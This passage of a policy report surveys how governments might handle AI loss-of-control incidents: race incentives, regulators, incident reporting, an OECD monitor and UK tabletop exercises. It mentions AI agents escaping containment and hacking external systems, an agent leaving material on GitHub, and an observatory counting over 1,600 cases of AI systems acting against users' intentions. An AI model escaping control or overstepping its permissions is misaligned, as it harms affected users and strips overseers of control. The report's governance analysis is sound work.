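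Katzke and Futerman accept that a rational state might still race to build superintelligence. They imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it does so, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. If American leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement would change their minds only if it reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent.

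Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could do this because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, when private companies develop the most capable models and sell them to millions of customers. Their argument also applies only to superintelligence, and they distinguish a race to build it from American efforts to keep a general technological lead. A government could accept their reasoning and still rush ordinary AI agents into service. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, but that conclusion also depends on how governments judge the risks.

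### Other possible owners

A civilian regulator could publish a threshold and refuse to approve systems that don't meet it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft designs. The European Union comes closest to this for AI. Its code of practice treats loss of control as a systemic risk that developers must assess and reduce, and the AI Act lets the European Commission demand information and evaluate models. But the act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a defence ministry's AI agents could escape scrutiny.

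A testing institute with legal powers could reduce dependence on companies. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and a defined government response. The US National Transportation Safety Board is a partial model because it can compel evidence after a crash but can only recommend changes. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, assess how likely loss of control is.

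UK AISI has no such powers, but it has handled an incident with a company that cooperated voluntarily. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes how the institute worked with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove what an agent had left there, suspend the account and notify affected users. Incidents would be harder to handle if the company refused to cooperate or the agent had spread to several countries.

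An arrangement between states is the only one of these proposals that could cover both American and Chinese laboratories. Chatham House observes that such arrangements usually follow disasters. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, and set up the Financial Stability Board after the financial crisis of 2007–08. The board brings together officials from rival economies but cannot force them to follow its advice. A similar body for AI could agree on warning signs and compare incidents, while national authorities kept the power to shut systems down.

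The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, already runs a public monitor of AI incidents. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) is the monitor's entry on the summer's escapes. The monitor relies on news reports, so it cannot detect an incident that a company or government keeps quiet.

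### What governments had adopted by December 2026

Reporting rules had made the most progress. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers must report to the state, normally within 15 days. The European code also covers the risk, but developers sign it voluntarily and can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

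China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing shows that Chinese officials expect AI emergencies, but not whether they have planned for an AI system that nobody controls.

UK AISI has funded something like a watch office, the Loss of Control Observatory, since February 2026, according to a summary on the website 0dev. The summary says that by August the observatory had counted 1,664 incidents in which AI systems acted against their users' intentions. If the figure is right, most of these incidents were presumably minor. UK AISI also helped to develop exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues,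 2026) reports that 15 to 20 officials in each country played cabinet ministers facing an AI crisis.

No government had publicly adopted the institute's warning levels or required its agencies to follow Apollo's playbook. Trump's June memorandum has a similar aim in that it requires controllable systems, but its published text does not direct agencies to limit an agent's affordances or permissions in this way. The bill that would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown was still a proposal.

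Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that the Super Intelligence Force had set up committees on incident reporting and response, infrastructure, and accountability. Hindustan Times reports that the force's charter raises the question of whether laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government, and that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised it for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. The force's recommendations are due by February 2027, when its charter expires, so other officials may have to carry them out.
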